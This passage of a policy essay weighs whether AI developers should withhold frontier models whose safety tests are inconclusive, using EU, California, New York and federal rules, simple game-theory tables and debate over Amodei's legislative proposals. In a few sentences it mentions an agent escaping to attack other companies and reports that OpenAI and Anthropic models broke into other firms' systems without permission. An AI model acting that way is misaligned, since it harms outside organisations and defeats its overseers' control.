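The safety chapter of the EU code, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule of "withhold unless shown safe". Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments, including the possibility that their tests did not bring out the model's full ability. A developer that cannot determine whether the risks are acceptable should therefore not go ahead.

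The code is weaker in practice because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show another way that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the code. Under the Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it would have to justify doing so. Much of the burden of proof would then return to the Commission when a company has not signed.

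California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act imposes no general duty to withhold a model that nobody can evaluate. But it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a promise to withhold a model becomes legally enforceable once it is in the framework. OpenAI's designated framework under the Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes a promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high.

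This gives companies a reason to promise little in the legally binding document. OpenAI keeps the practices that go beyond its legal duties in the Preparedness Framework. thezvi notes that Anthropic likewise wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, and sees this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". A developer can also change the framework required by law if it publishes the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

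The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. Even the original ban might not have covered a model whose evaluation was inconclusive, because the state would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable.

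An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget sets the federal rule, which binds agencies that use AI rather than companies that build it. An agency must stop using a high-impact system, such as one that largely determines who receives a benefit, if it has not followed minimum practices that include testing before deployment. The agency can grant itself a waiver in some circumstances, and small, time-limited pilots are exempt. The rule is much less strict about inconclusive tests than about missing ones, because an agency that tested a system but learned little from the results could still have met the testing requirement.

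The federal government has so far relied on promises from frontier developers. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as using internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

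### Why one developer's caution depends on another's

A developer may want to wait for better evidence but expect to lose the market if it does. Suppose companies A and B each have a new model whose evaluation result is undetermined, and each can ship now or wait for better tests. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first. The figures are invented and already account for whatever each company would pay for harm its model causes.

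| | B waits | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A ships** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A earns 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A earns 2 by shipping and nothing by waiting. A therefore ships whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each earns 2, but each would have earned 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A sincere promise from B to wait would not solve it, because A would earn more by shipping alone than by waiting too.

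Now suppose that a developer which ships on inadequate evidence can expect to pay a penalty of 1.5. Shipping alone is then worth 2.5, and shipping when the other company also ships is worth 0.5. A now does better to wait if B waits, but still does better to ship if B ships. This is called an assurance game, because each company would wait if it were sure that the other would. If A thinks B will wait with probability $p$, it should wait when

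$$3p > 2.5p + 0.5(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is above one half. If the expected penalty rises to 2.5, shipping is worth 1.5 alone and −0.5 together, so each company waits whatever the other does.

In this example, a penalty below $1 billion changes nothing, one between $1 billion and $2 billion makes trust useful, and one above $2 billion makes trust unnecessary. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Liability for the damage itself could be much larger, but only if victims can trace the harm to the model.

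The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be assured that all of them will wait. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If A has five rivals, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of waiting, the chance that all five wait is 59 per cent. If each has an 85 per cent chance, it falls to 44 per cent. If one defector would harm A as much as B's defection does in the table, A would wait in the first case and ship in the second.

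Developers face this choice again with every new model, which makes cooperation easier. Take the original table, without penalties, and suppose that each company waits until the other breaks ranks, after which both always ship. Let $\delta$ be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the current one. Waiting is then at least as good as shipping if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

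This holds when $\delta$ is at least one half. But a company that expects the next model to decide the whole race gives later rounds little weight, so cooperation is most likely to fail when developers think the stakes are highest.

Each company also has to know whether the other waited. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run or will see the run begin. Evaluators working inside the companies could check such claims. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei expects voluntary coordination to work better with permanent embedded evaluators. He adds that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to delay their products.

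### If a rival ships anyway

A developer that expects its rival to release a model may decide that withholding its own would achieve nothing. Anthropic's old footnote and OpenAI's exception for competition both rely on a version of this argument. The argument holds in some cases, depending on the kind of harm and which company is ahead.

The two models may have different defects. If each has a 20 per cent chance of a serious defect, independent of the other, the chance that at least one is defective is 36 per cent. If only one company releases its model, the chance is 20 per cent. Withholding the other model therefore helps with harms that a single defective model can cause, such as an agent escaping and attacking other companies. It also leaves criminals with only one model whose safeguards they can test for weaknesses. The benefit is smaller if the two companies train their models in similar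 ways, because the models are then more likely to share defects.

Withholding a system may do nothing to reduce harms that grow with use. If a developer withholds its model and all its customers move to a competitor's, just as many people use a system that nobody has adequately evaluated, and the expected number of failures stays the same. A single defect in the competitor's model could also then affect every customer at once.

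Withholding a model can delay public access to its level of ability, but only if the company withholding it is ahead of its competitors. Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B. If A waits three months, nobody outside A can use a model that capable during that time, and security teams have longer to prepare. Once B has released a comparable model, further waiting by A no longer delays public access.

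Cautious companies may also influence their rivals. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious motive to believe this, but Altman did match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators soon after Amodei announced it. thezvi replies that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages other companies to race, and that this is a bad trade if its safety standards are still far too low.

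Delaying releases may spread among AI developers less easily than giving evaluators access. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra weeks earlier.

### What has caution cost?

There is little good evidence on how much developers lose by waiting. Anthropic's most credible statement on the subject is probably in its share prospectus, where a false claim would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches reports that the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. It also reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A developer that is rarely more than a few months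 ahead can't delay that long many times and stay in front.

Amodei estimates that American developers lead Chinese developers by 6 to 12 months at most in ordinary circumstances. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if it slowed progress by the full six weeks. These are his own estimates, and he has reasons to emphasise both how much Anthropic has sacrificed and how much room there is to slow down.

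OpenAI also lost time to its pauses in August and September. The Free Press Journal reports that, in August, many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. It is hard to tell how much these delays hurt OpenAI, because a customer who waits a few weeks for a new model may not move to a rival.

The 15.9 per cent rise in Anthropic's shares on the day it announced its six-week delay is weak evidence of how investors value caution. MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, so investors should already have known about part of the delay.

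The share price was already unstable. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that it fell to $73.85 on 25 November and was at $102.34 early in the afternoon of 30 November, up 11.38 per cent on the day. The previous close must have been about $92, so the shares had already recovered by about 24 per cent before Amodei published his essay.

Whether customers leave would be a fairer test, but it may be too early to run it. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic still released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Any gap caused by the delay in training would appear only when the next model arrives late.

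### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei had already asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous systems in June, as Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*, reported. On 30 November, he proposed five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

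- **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block release, internal use or training if the risk to society was unacceptable.
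- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access close to that of its employees.
- **A waiting period.** A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models for about 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the period.
- **Pacing.** An agency could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without meeting the matching safety and security requirements.

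The two blocking powers would treat inconclusive test results differently. Under the second principle, the government would have to find the risk unacceptable, so a developer could argue that inconclusive tests had not shown this and release the model. Under the fifth, a model above the threshold would have to meet the requirements before release. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece with a detailed summary, explains that the agency could use this power even against a model that posed no imminent risk.

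Only the fifth principle is therefore close to a duty to withhold, and how close depends on what the agency requires. It might require just certain filters and locks. If it also required the developer to show that its tests could detect most serious defects, it would be imposing an evaluability threshold. The agency would also need a rule for models whose abilities it could not measure, and a way to set the capability threshold. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity is one candidate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models, though he also saw drawbacks in such a limit.

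The waiting period would give people time to study a model before it shaped its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If staff used a model equally often each day and saw no serious misbehaviour, the upper bound on the rate of such misbehaviour would be about a sixth as high after 90 days as after 14. But with a 90-day wait, a company that finished a new model every six months could use each one in its capability research for only about three months before the next arrived, although it could keep using older models throughout.

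Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he also argues that following the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. The threat of lawsuits would increase the expected penalty for releasing a system too early, and could move developers from the prisoner's dilemma towards the assurance game.

The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that sweeping Democratic victories in November's midterm elections made safety legislation more likely. The Associated Press expects Democrats to get some help from sceptical Republicans, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry.

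### Who would regulate, and what about China?

Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts they would be effective, because a company could meet the requirements with a report that revealed little. This problem is worse when results are undetermined, because a developer has more freedom in describing them than in describing a clear failure.

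Others think the proposals would serve Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning it wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he later compared federal testing to the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests and that China would win.

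Large companies can bear fixed costs more easily than small ones, and a rule that slows every developer equally tends to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. Peltzman's findings on drug approval show that a regulator can delay useful products without filtering out many bad ones. But only a few companies train frontier models, so if the law covers only them, the queue for review should be short.

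Hot Air quotes a critic who says that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic would set the threshold for frontier models at $10^{25}$ training operations, about a hundredth of what current frontier models use and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. If the critic is right, the draft conflicts with Amodei's assurance that the rules would fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Congress could fix this by choosing a higher threshold and raising it as models grow.

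Hot Air also argues that the available evaluators are too closely tied to Anthropic through funding and personal relationships to be independent. The field is small, so some ties are likely. A law could require evaluators to disclose them, forbid evaluators from assessing companies that fund them, and pay for evaluations through an industry-wide levy.

A regulator might abuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for at least some of these decisions, but the details would matter. When the government revoked access to Fable, nobody seemed to know what evidence would restore it. An agency with blocking powers should have to publish its standard in advance, give reasons, meet a deadline and allow an appeal.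 If it missed the deadline, the restriction should expire after a short, fixed time, so that the agency could not ban a model by failing to decide.

Competition from China is the most common objection. An American law would bind American developers, and Hot Air points out that Chinese companies publish the weights of new models nearly every month. It says one of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on an index of model performance. If that score reflected all of the models' abilities, the American lead would be much shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Amodei estimates. However, a single index is a weak measure of the gap, and Amodei's estimate is also uncertain.

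Suppose he is right and the wait is 90 days. If each wait slowed American progress by the full 90 days, two would use up a six-month lead and four a one-year lead. In practice, the loss would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working on the next model. Amodei's main answer is to slow China as well, by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. thezvi agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But export controls work slowly and can be evaded, so Congress would have to measure the lead regularly and adjust the waiting period if the lead shrank.

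An agreement with China would deal with the problem more directly, and the two governments have at least set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither has welcomed a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes Trump's reply to Amodei's September essay as "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But according to Hot Air, China's safety framework warns about AI that improves itself, so the two governments share at least one of the worries behind the proposals.

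Some people think the risks are overstated. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, questioned Amodei's warnings at the White House (Stan, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, 2026). In September, he had argued against slowing down and advised developers to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). In December, he told Congress that winning the global AI competition was imperative for American security and prosperity (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, and the export controls Amodei supports would reduce its sales. Huang's interest in speed is at least as strong as Anthropic's interest in regulation, but neither interest is evidence of who is right.

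Sacks made the more careful argument in May 2025. He accepted that losing control of a superintelligent system was a legitimate concern, but said people were exaggerating it to a level for which there was "simply no evidence". In the earlier decision model, this amounts to a low estimate, before testing, of the chance of a serious defect. If that chance is low enough, a duty to withhold would do more harm than good.

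The incidents of 2026 have weakened his case more for some risks than for others. Nobody has shown that a current model could take control of the world, and people can still reasonably disagree about how likely that is. But models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems without permission. A law requiring better evidence before developers give such agents internet access would address a kind of harm that has already happened.
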